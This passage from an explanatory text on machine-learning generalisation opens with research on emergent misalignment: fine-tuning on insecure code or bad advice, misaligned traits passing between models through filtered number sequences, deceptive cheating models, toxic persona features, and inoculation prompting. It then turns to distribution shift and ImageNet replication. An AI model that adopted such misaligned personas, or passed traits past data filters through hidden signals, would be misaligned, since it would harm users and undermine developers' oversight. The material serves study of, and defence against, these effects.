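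The number of bad examples needed to misalign a model depends on the data. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Insecure code caused mild misalignment when it made up 75% of the set, while 25% was enough for subtly wrong health advice. Because the size of the set was fixed, the number and share of bad examples changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reversing the misalignment took much less data. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, from a different domain, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

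The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on how the questions are asked. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked models to respond in the form of Python code, even from models that had shown no misalignment on ordinary questions. A rate of zero on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning had no wider effect.

Most of these data sets are artificial, and more realistic ones have milder effects. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

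### Side effects of harmless data

Harmless examples can also change a model's wider behaviour. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and the model then answered as if it were the 19th century. The mixture calculation fits this case too. Old bird names are much more likely in a 19th-century text than in a modern one, so each name raises the odds that the writer is from the 19th century. Such a writer would also have old-fashioned views on other subjects.

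In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, although none of the answers was harmful. A model trained on popular tastes did not become misaligned.

Researchers had found, by hand or by accident, a few dozen data sets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways before Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. In one of their methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible data sets, each of which becomes about 150 questions and answers. The program fine-tunes a small model on each set and measures whether an unrelated target behaviour becomes more common. A set also scores higher for looking like ordinary training data and for having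 an effect that is hard to guess. The program keeps the descriptions that score best and asks the language model to vary them.

Ye and colleagues used this and three other methods to find 6,575 data sets that each raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, including the 19th-century character. One set contains everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the sets and tried to pick a behaviour that each set induced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. The effects were often small, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

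Such side effects also occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a set of business-skill examples made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Fine-tuning examples can also change a model's behaviour when they have no visible connection to the change, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They discarded every response that was not a plain sequence in the required format. They then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Training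 on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. This time the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In another version, the teacher solved school mathematics problems step by step, and Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that a second model classified as harmless. That student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

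The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same model or from closely matched ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change the preferences of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company, and numbers from Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably change those of GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they share their initial weights. This pattern suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden message about owls, since other models should have been able to pick one up. Putting the numbers into the student's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no effect.

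Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the condition, and the idea is easy to follow for squared loss. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and L any loss, such as one that is low when the model prefers owls. The teacher takes one small gradient step on L, which changes its weights by Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀). On any set of inputs, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a gradient step, with step size η, towards the teacher's outputs on those inputs. Its weights change by

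ηJᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in a direction that also reduces L, provided the teacher's outputs on these inputs have changed. The inputs can be number sequences or pure noise. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different and the overlap can be positive or negative.

The theorem covers one small training step and does not predict how strong the final effect will be. In practice the strength varies, and preferences for some animals did not transfer in some models. Even so, a filter that checks only the meaning of the data cannot be relied on to block a trait. This matters because developers routinely train models on the outputs of earlier versions. The effect also complicates the study of emergent misalignment, since researchers often use a misbehaving model to generate their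 training examples. Cloud and colleagues suggest that hidden signals in the examples, as well as their content, may account for some of those results.

### Competing explanations

There is evidence that models contain something like the mixture of characters used above as an illustration. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large collection. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then added each one in turn to the model's activations, a technique called steering, to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest influence is most active in speech by morally questionable characters and in prompts that tell a chatbot to play a rogue.

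Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the model's answers showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues argue that strengthening such a persona reduces the training loss because it makes bad advice more probable, and that this also strengthens the persona's other behaviour.

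Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% or brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results are good evidence that the features can cause the behaviour and come from pretraining. They don't show that one feature explains everything, since Wang and colleagues found that different bad data sets led to different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

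Another explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. The minimum-norm fit shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning has to change a model's output by 1 on programming requests, using two features. The general feature, the rogue character, has the value 3 on every input, while the narrow feature has the value 1 on programming requests and 0 on everything else. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The general feature therefore supplies 0.9 of the required change and also changes the output by 0.9 on every other question. If its value were only 0.3, the change on other questions would be about 0.08.

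There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was enough to cause broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. This suggests that the broad change is "easy to specify". But Betley and colleagues found evidence against the explanation when they tracked a model during training. Its code became less secure before its other answers became more misaligned, so the broad change did not come first. The two explanations are compatible, since persona features could be the general features that make the broad change easy.

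The same fine-tuning examples affect some models more than others. Yang and Park (2026) argue in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* that this depends partly on luck in pretraining. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

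Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. It depended much more on the pretraining seed than on the fine-tuning seed, except for models near the threshold between success and failure. Accuracy on new examples of the kind they were trained on was typically 89%, and models that failed the mixed test often did as well on these examples as models that passed. This is another case of underspecification, but the difference between the models already exists before fine-tuning and shows up only afterwards.

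Yang and Park traced the difference to the internal map of the cities that each model had formed. When they supplied the true coordinates, accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Matching the good model's internal states raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, but matching its output probabilities had no effect. A similar transfer in Pythia-160M, a small public language model, raised accuracy from 22% to 40% on questions that combine two facts.

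These results show that pretraining can decide how fine-tuning generalises, but they come mostly from an artificial world and concern a useful skill rather than a change of character. Luck seems to matter less for the side effects of ordinary-looking data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, 72% of the data sets had the same effect in all five other models tested, which came from two families. The share was 84% for data sets whose effect language models could predict from the examples, and 53% for those whose effect none of them predicted. Perhaps all models learn much the same characters from similar text, while the less predictable effects depend more on the details of the individual model.

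### Changing what the model learns from the same examples

Developers may need to train a model on examples that teach an unwanted trait, perhaps because the only good demonstrations of a skill also show a bad habit. Tan and colleagues propose inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each example but otherwise leaves the examples unchanged. After training, they remove the instruction.

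In one demonstration, every training example was a mathematics question answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

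The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, which greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. This shows that training can teach the narrow behaviour without most of the wider misalignment.

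Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. In the mixture calculation, the instruction already accounts for the saboteur, so the examples add no further evidence for him. Two of their tests support this explanation. In one, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the insecure code had no effect. In the other, they taught a model that a character called Alice always writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. The explanation also covers the teaching control, where the user's request for insecure code serves the same purpose as the instruction.

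Inoculation makes a trait less likely to appear by default, but does not remove it. The sentence "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, although it had not appeared in training and does not ask for malice. In tests on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produced an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculated training examples. Similar wording predicted this less well. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a harmless-looking prompt could undo the protection.

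The instruction also has to be one the model would follow. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to inoculate against emergent misalignment often failed to produce the bad behaviour in the original model, possibly because it refused. Earlier work found that inoculation is less effective in such cases. The method can also suppress too much. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

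Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the model's activations instead of its prompts. The developers first find a direction v, of length 1, that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation h by

h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. Training then has to fit the examples without that concept, and the developers restore the normal activations afterwards. In the example with two features, removing the general one leaves w₂ = 1 as the only way to fit the programming requests, and the answers to other questions do not change.

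Betley and colleagues report that suppressing such directions during training can substantially reduce misalignment. But someone has to identify the unwanted concept first, a weakness the method shares with shortcut remedies that need group labels. If several directions represent the concept, training can use any that are not suppressed. If the task itself needs the direction, suppressing it will make the task harder to learn.

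### When training generalises too little

Fine-tuning does not always have broad effects. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 3,000 scenarios to manage actions such as purchase orders in a simulated company. Each action depends on conditions, such as a supplier's certificate. If a condition fails, the model should withdraw the action unless another complete set of conditions still supports it. The original training set had no cases with this alternative support, and an enriched version included some.

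Training on either set made the model's decisions far better overall. But in 34 test cases where alternative support remained, the model trained on the original set wrongly withdrew the action 26 times, while the models trained on the enriched set each did so at most once. Every prompt included the rule about alternative support and a worked example. The model trained on the original set followed a simpler rule instead, because withdrawing whenever a condition failed had always been right in its training examples. Running to the right had likewise always found the coin in CoinRun.

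Fine-tuning also made the model worse at applying another rule, which forbids certain combinations of actions and requires the model to reduce the scope of the last action. Neither training set included such combinations. Before fine-tuning, the model handled 20 of 40 test cases correctly, and the four fine-tuned versions handled between 0 and 9.

Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the enriched set differed from the original in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of any one improvement. Pretraining may explain the contrast with emergent misalignment. Stories about villains are common in pretraining text, so a few thousand bad answers can strengthen a character that already exists in the model. The simulator's rules are specific to it, and pretraining had probably not combined them into a single behaviour that fine-tuning could select.

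Adding the missing cases did not always teach the distinction either. The enriched set also covered permissions that one agent passes to another. Some lapse when the first agent loses its own permission, and others remain valid. In one group of tests, the enriched models correctly withdrew between 26 and 41 of the 55 actions whose permission had lapsed, compared with 13 for the original version. But they correctly kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 whose permission was still valid, compared with 12. They seem to have learned to withdraw more often without learning to tell the two kinds of permission apart.

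## What happens when the inputs change

Cases missing from the training data, like those missing from Abouzahra's simulator, do no harm until they appear in use. The harm then depends on how often they appear, so a model's error rate can change a great deal even if the model doesn't.

Say the nursery has a camera at its gate, and a classifier decides whether each image shows a person. Day images make up 90% of the training distribution and night images 10%. On held-out images, the classifier is wrong on 2% of the day images and 20% of the night images, so its measured error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In winter, half of the images are taken at night. The classifier's error rate on each kind of image stays the same, but its overall error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

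Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, writes the change in risk for a mix of two conditions as a product:

change in risk = (new share − old share) × (difference between the two error rates)

For the gate camera, this is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 percentage points. The change would be zero if the mix stayed the same or if the classifier were equally good by day and by night.

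### Which part of the distribution changes

The probability of meeting an input x together with a label y splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the label. Researchers name each kind of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

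In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. The gate camera is an example, because winter brings more night images but doesn't change whether a given image shows a person.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but those who have it cough and run a fever just as flu patients did before.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. After a change in the tax law, an income that used to fall in the lower tax band may fall in the higher one.

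Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. A cough is more likely to mean flu during an epidemic, for example, but only because a larger share of patients have flu. Covariate shift and label shift therefore usually can't both hold, and they call for different corrections. Which one to assume depends on how the data are generated. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) assumes label shift for medical diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Real shifts can combine all three kinds.

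### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, labelled data from the training distribution P can show what the risk will be on the deployment distribution Q. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. It is the same under P and Q, because neither the model nor P(y | x) has changed. Then

R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × L(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. The right-hand side is an average over P in which each input has the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

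In the gate example, a day image has the weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and a night image 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 held-out images, 900 show the day, with 18 mistakes, and 100 show the night, with 20 mistakes. The weighted error rate is

(18 × 5/9 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = (10 + 100) / 1,000 = 11%

The nursery can calculate this before winter, without a single labelled winter image, if it knows what the share of night images will be.

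Developers usually don't know Q(x)/P(x) and have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs. They can do this by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. A night image is five times as common in winter as in the training data, so this classifier should give odds of 5 to 1 that the image comes from winter. These odds are the image's weight. Developers can also use the weights in the training loss, although, as with counterexamples, this has no effect once a network has memorised the heavily weighted images.

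Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a small part of the sample now carries much of the weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this by the effective sample size, expressed as a share of the n examples:

effective share = (Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

The 1,000 weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective share is 1,000² / (1,000 × 2,778) = 36%. By this measure, the reweighted images are worth 360 images taken in winter.

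However, the measure depends only on the weights, and most of the classifier's mistakes are on the heavily weighted night images. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a variance formula that accounts for where the mistakes fall. For the gate camera, the formula gives the 11% estimate a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 1,000 labelled winter images. The reweighted sample is therefore only about as precise as 230 labelled winter images.

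*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that with more extreme weights, the estimate can depend on a few examples or even one. Guarantees for weighted learning require the average squared weight to be finite, and in practice it often isn't. Pournaderi proves that this condition determines whether the error of a weighted estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that the largest weight doesn't affect this. When the average is infinite, the error can shrink much more slowly. In one case his theory covers, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples instead of four.

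Extreme weights are more likely when the inputs have many features. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features cannot increase the effective share for the whole distribution. If winter images differed from the training images in five independent ways, each as large as the difference in the share of night images, the effective share would be 0.36⁵ = 0.6%, and 1,000 images would count as about six. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of features before calculating weights. But the weighted estimate will be wrong if the developers leave out a feature that shifts and that the error rate depends on.

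### Inputs that training never had

Importance weighting also requires every kind of deployment input to occur in the training distribution. Suppose no training images show snow, but the winter images are 20% snow, 40% day without snow and 40% night without snow. The weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for the day images without snow and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the night images without snow. The weighted mistakes add up to 8 + 80 = 88, or 8.8% of the 1,000 images.

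These 8.8 points come from the images without snow. The classifier could be right on every image with snow or wrong on all of them, so its winter error rate could be anywhere from 8.8% to 28.8%. A million more training images without snow would not change this range. To narrow it, the nursery needs either labelled images with snow or an assumption, for example that snow is no harder for the classifier than darkness. With that assumption, the error rate is at most 8.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.8%.

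The problem can be detected in this case because the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, and the missing 0.2 is the share of images with snow. But many people divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which hides the problem and gives 88/800 = 11%, the same figure as for a winter without snow.

### Estimating label shift without labels

Under label shift, unlabelled data and an existing classifier are enough to estimate the new share of each label. Suppose a version of the leaf classifier labels 90% of diseased leaves and 5% of healthy ones as diseased. These rates, measured on a labelled test set, are part of the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label results in each predicted label. In the training distribution, 20% of the leaves are diseased.

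The next season, the classifier answers "diseased" for 39% of the new photographs, which nobody has labelled. If q is the new share of diseased leaves, then

0.90 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.39

so q is 0.34/0.85 = 40%. With more than two labels, there is one such equation for each possible answer. In matrix form, they are Cq = m, where C contains the rates from the confusion matrix and m the share of each answer on the new data. The solution is q = C⁻¹m.

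Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C has an inverse. With two labels, C has an inverse if the classifier answers "diseased" at different rates for diseased and healthy leaves. Better classifiers give more precise estimates. If the 39% is off by one point, the estimate of q is off by 1/0.85, or about 1.2 points. With a classifier that answers "diseased" for 55% of diseased leaves and 45% of healthy ones, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

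Once the nursery knows q, it can also correct individual answers. Diseased leaves are now 40/20 = 2 times as common as in training, and healthy leaves are 60/80 = 0.75 times as common. Suppose the classifier's probabilities were accurate on P, and it gives a leaf a 30% probability of disease. The nursery then has to multiply the odds of 30 to 70 by 2/0.75. This raises the probability of disease to 53%, so the most likely answer changes from "healthy" to "diseased".

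All of this assumes that diseased and healthy leaves each look as they did before. If 20% of the leaves were still diseased but poor light had raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 26%, the classifier would also have labelled 39% of the photographs diseased, and the calculation would wrongly have indicated an outbreak.

### Changes that the inputs do not show

Concept shift is harder to deal with because it can happen without any change in the inputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' emails and then has to work for a new user. The filter will probably be useful if people mostly agree on what spam is. But suppose the new user gets the same kinds of email as everybody else, and 10% of them are newsletters that she wants to read and others consider spam. A filter that made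 no mistakes for the other users would be wrong about 10% of her mail.

Analysing her unlabelled emails could not reveal this, because they have the same distribution as everyone else's. Monitoring the inputs for drift would detect snow at the nursery's gate, but it would detect nothing here. The evidence has to come from labels, such as the one she provides when she moves a newsletter out of the spam folder.

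### A bound for any kind of shift

Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all three kinds of shift. For yes/no problems, every model f in a chosen family satisfies

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error rate on the training distribution.

The second term compares the two input distributions. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of inputs from P and some share of inputs from Q. Half the divergence, ½ d(P, Q), is the largest difference between these two shares across all such pairs. In the gate example without snow, two models that agree on all day images and disagree on all night images would disagree on 10% of P and 50% of Q. If the family contains such a pair, ½ d is 40 percentage points.

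The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single model can achieve. Suppose the best model for the gate is wrong on 0.5% of day images and 5.5% of night images. Its error rate is then 1% on P and 3% on Q, so λ is 4 points. The bound is then 3.8 + 40 + 4 = 47.8%, although the true error rate in winter is 11%. Most of the difference arises because the bound allows for models that are right by day and always wrong at night.

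The proof compares f with that best model, h*. When f is wrong on an input from Q, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so R(f, Q) is at most h*'s error rate on Q plus the rate of disagreement on Q. By the definition of d, the rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½ d higher than the rate on P. When the models disagree on an input from P, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement on P is at most R(f, P) plus h*'s error rate on P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

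A test set from P provides the first term. Unlabelled inputs provide information about the second, again through a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs. If its average accuracy on the two sets is a, the estimate of ½ d is 2a − 1. For the gate camera, the best rule labels every night image "winter" and every day image "training". It is right for 50% of the winter images and 90% of the training images, so a is 70% and the estimate is 0.4.

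In practice, this estimate is only a lower limit on the divergence, because there may be a better way to separate the two sets. The bound strictly needs an upper limit, which Ben-David and colleagues note is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. They tested the estimate by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of other kinds of product, such as books or electronics, and applying them to clothing reviews. The greater the estimated distance from clothing, the more mistakes the classifiers made. However, the numerical values of the bounds were useless for books and DVDs, since the distance alone was well above 50 points.

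We can't estimate the third term without labels from Q. Two winters could have exactly the same images as the training data, one with the same labels and the other with every label reversed. The divergence is zero in both, and λ is small in the first. In the second, a model misclassifies on Q exactly the images it classifies correctly on P, so its two error rates add up to 100% and λ is 100 points. We can't tell the two winters apart from unlabelled images, but the classifier's error rate is 3.8% in the first and 96.2% in the second.

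Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled data from Q to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from P. They ignored λ for the product reviews because a single classifier that counts positive and negative words would probably work well for all products. This is a reasonable judgement about language, but the unlabelled reviews could not have confirmed it.

Training can also combine a modest number of labelled examples from Q with the older data. Ben-David and colleagues used their theory to work out how much weight each set should get. For linear classifiers with 1,600 features and a divergence typical of their reviews, the bound favours leaving out the older data, however plentiful, once there are more than about 3,130 labelled examples from Q.

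### When nobody knows whether the shift will come

The forecast of 11% for the gate camera relies on knowing the winter mix. If the share of night images is s, the error rate is 2% + 18% × s. Without a forecast of s, we know only that the error rate lies between 2% and 20%, which is the rate on the worse group. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group accuracy is useful because it gives an upper limit on the error rate for every possible mix of the groups, provided that the images within each group don't change.

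If we assign a probability to the shift, we can calculate an expected error rate, but the actual rate will differ from it. For example, if there is a 30% chance that the night share rises to one half and a 70% chance that it stays at one tenth, the expected error rate is 6%, while the actual rate will be either 11% or 3.8%.

Poudel studied this problem with share prices, which have calm periods and crises. He used 25 years of daily data on ten stock indices and trained five kinds of model to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. He trained each model on eight years of data and tested it on the following two. For each of the 84 resulting periods, he calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how much calm and crisis days differ.

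The correlation between the penalty and the change in the models' error rates was 0.73 when he used the share of crisis days that actually occurred in the two test years. It fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when he estimated that share from the training years. The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change in the share of crisis days is a factor in both of the quantities being correlated. The second is more informative. A classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones almost perfectly, yet eight years of data contained too few switches between crisis and calm to show how common crises would be in the next two years.

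More data from calm periods cannot solve this problem. Poudel proves that when a model is trained only on calm days, the probability of a crisis adds a penalty in the worst case that does not shrink as the sample grows. The proof uses two possible kinds of crisis that require different answers. The calm data are the same for both, so the model cannot learn from them which answer will be needed.

### When the model causes the shift

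Some shifts happen because people act on the model's predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true, as when drivers hear a forecast that a road will be clear and fill it.

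The deployment distribution then depends on the model, so we can write it as Q(f). The usual response is to retrain on the new data, deploy the new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution it causes, so that retraining would return the same model.

Retraining does not always reach such a model. For example, a road might fill up whenever the forecast is "clear" and stay clear whenever the forecast is "full". After the road fills up, retraining changes the forecast to "full", so the road stays clear and the next forecast is "clear". The forecasts alternate forever, and each one is wrong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining can fail if the response is too strong.

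A stable model does not always have the lowest risk either. In one of their examples, people belong to one of two groups, and the model predicts the probability of some event for each. In the first group, the probability is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The second group is the mirror image. The stable model predicts 75% for the first group, and the event then happens in exactly 75% of cases. But a model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower squared loss (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the event then happens in only 77% of cases. The higher prediction makes the outcomes less uncertain, which lowers the loss by more than the prediction's inaccuracy raises it.

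*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong. In its main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of viewing, and every predicted minute adds b minutes through promotion. If b is 0.5 and the first prediction is zero, retraining gives predictions of 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, which approach 4. If b is 1.5, the predictions are 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes and grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With b still at 1.5 and δ = 3, the predictions are 0.5, 0.69 and 0.76 minutes and approach 0.8.

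The prediction for a video whose quality is worth 4 minutes would end up at 1.6, so the platform ranks the two videos correctly. However, visitors watch the first video for 2 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.2 minutes, four times as long as predicted. Retraining no longer changes the predictions, but they are far from accurate. If promotion affects some videos more than others, even the ranking can be wrong.

The same kind of feedback occurs when developers train language models on text from earlier models. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, reports that retraining converges if the share of generated text is small enough. In the simplest case, each version exactly reproduces the mix of text it was trained on. If 60% of that mix comes from the previous version and the rest is real, any initial distortion shrinks to 60% of its size with each round, and to 8% of its original size after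 five rounds. This simple case leaves out the risk that a finite sample of generated text misses rare kinds of text, which then gradually disappear.

Perdomo and colleagues allow the data to change with the model, but they assume that the same model always produces the same response. Any guarantee for a changed distribution needs an assumption about what stays the same. Without one, the labels of the new inputs could be anything, as with the unseen inputs in the ten-bit world, and every error rate from 0 to 100% is possible. Labelled data from the new distribution allow a weaker assumption, but some assumption is still needed. Anyone who relies next season on the error limit from the growers' 1,000 photographs is assuming that the growers' leaves, phones and habits will not change.

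## How much performance falls on new data in practice

Researchers can measure how much accuracy models lose when conditions change, although nobody can fully check beforehand what will stay the same. In the mildest such test, they collect a new version of a well-known test set, following the original process as closely as possible, and compare the models' scores on both versions.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr, the photo site the original team had used, for pictures from roughly the same years and, like that team, paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and used them to test models from about ten years of research.

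Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where chance explains only about one point of the drop. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The model with the highest accuracy on the old ImageNet images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new ones and was still in the top three. Newer models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. This suggests that the old scores were not inflated by years of comparing models on the same test sets, because the newest models should then have lost the most.

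### Why the copies were harder

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the originals. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three. The sets differed in selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked a picture as an example of its class. The main set matched the selection frequencies of the original test set, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original when every picture had a selection frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher when the set used the most frequently selected pictures. Choosing different correctly labelled pictures therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

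The main copy was meant to be as easy as the original, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose we toss 1,024 fair coins ten times each and keep any that land heads every time. On average we keep one, which matches a two-headed coin by this measure but will land heads only half the time in further tosses. The raw Flickr results included many unclear pictures, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a new picture than for an ImageNet picture with the same frequency.

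Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the copy. They estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained after correcting for this bias.

The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point out that many pictures show objects from several ImageNet classes, while the usual test accepts only one answer. By their count, 48% of the new images and 16% of the old ones show several classes. Across the 315 networks they tested, accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points with the usual scoring, but by 0 to 11 points when they accepted any valid label, with 78 networks losing less than one point. Their count is open to doubt, because different teams relabelled the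 two sets. An earlier estimate, from 1,000 images of each set, was 30% for the old images and 34% for the new ones, which would make this explanation much less important.

The two sets of images may differ in other ways too. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that all the original images date from before 2012, while some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014. The explanations overlap, so we can't add up their shares of the drop. The selection of pictures and the scoring of answers probably caused most of it, leaving a smaller part unexplained.

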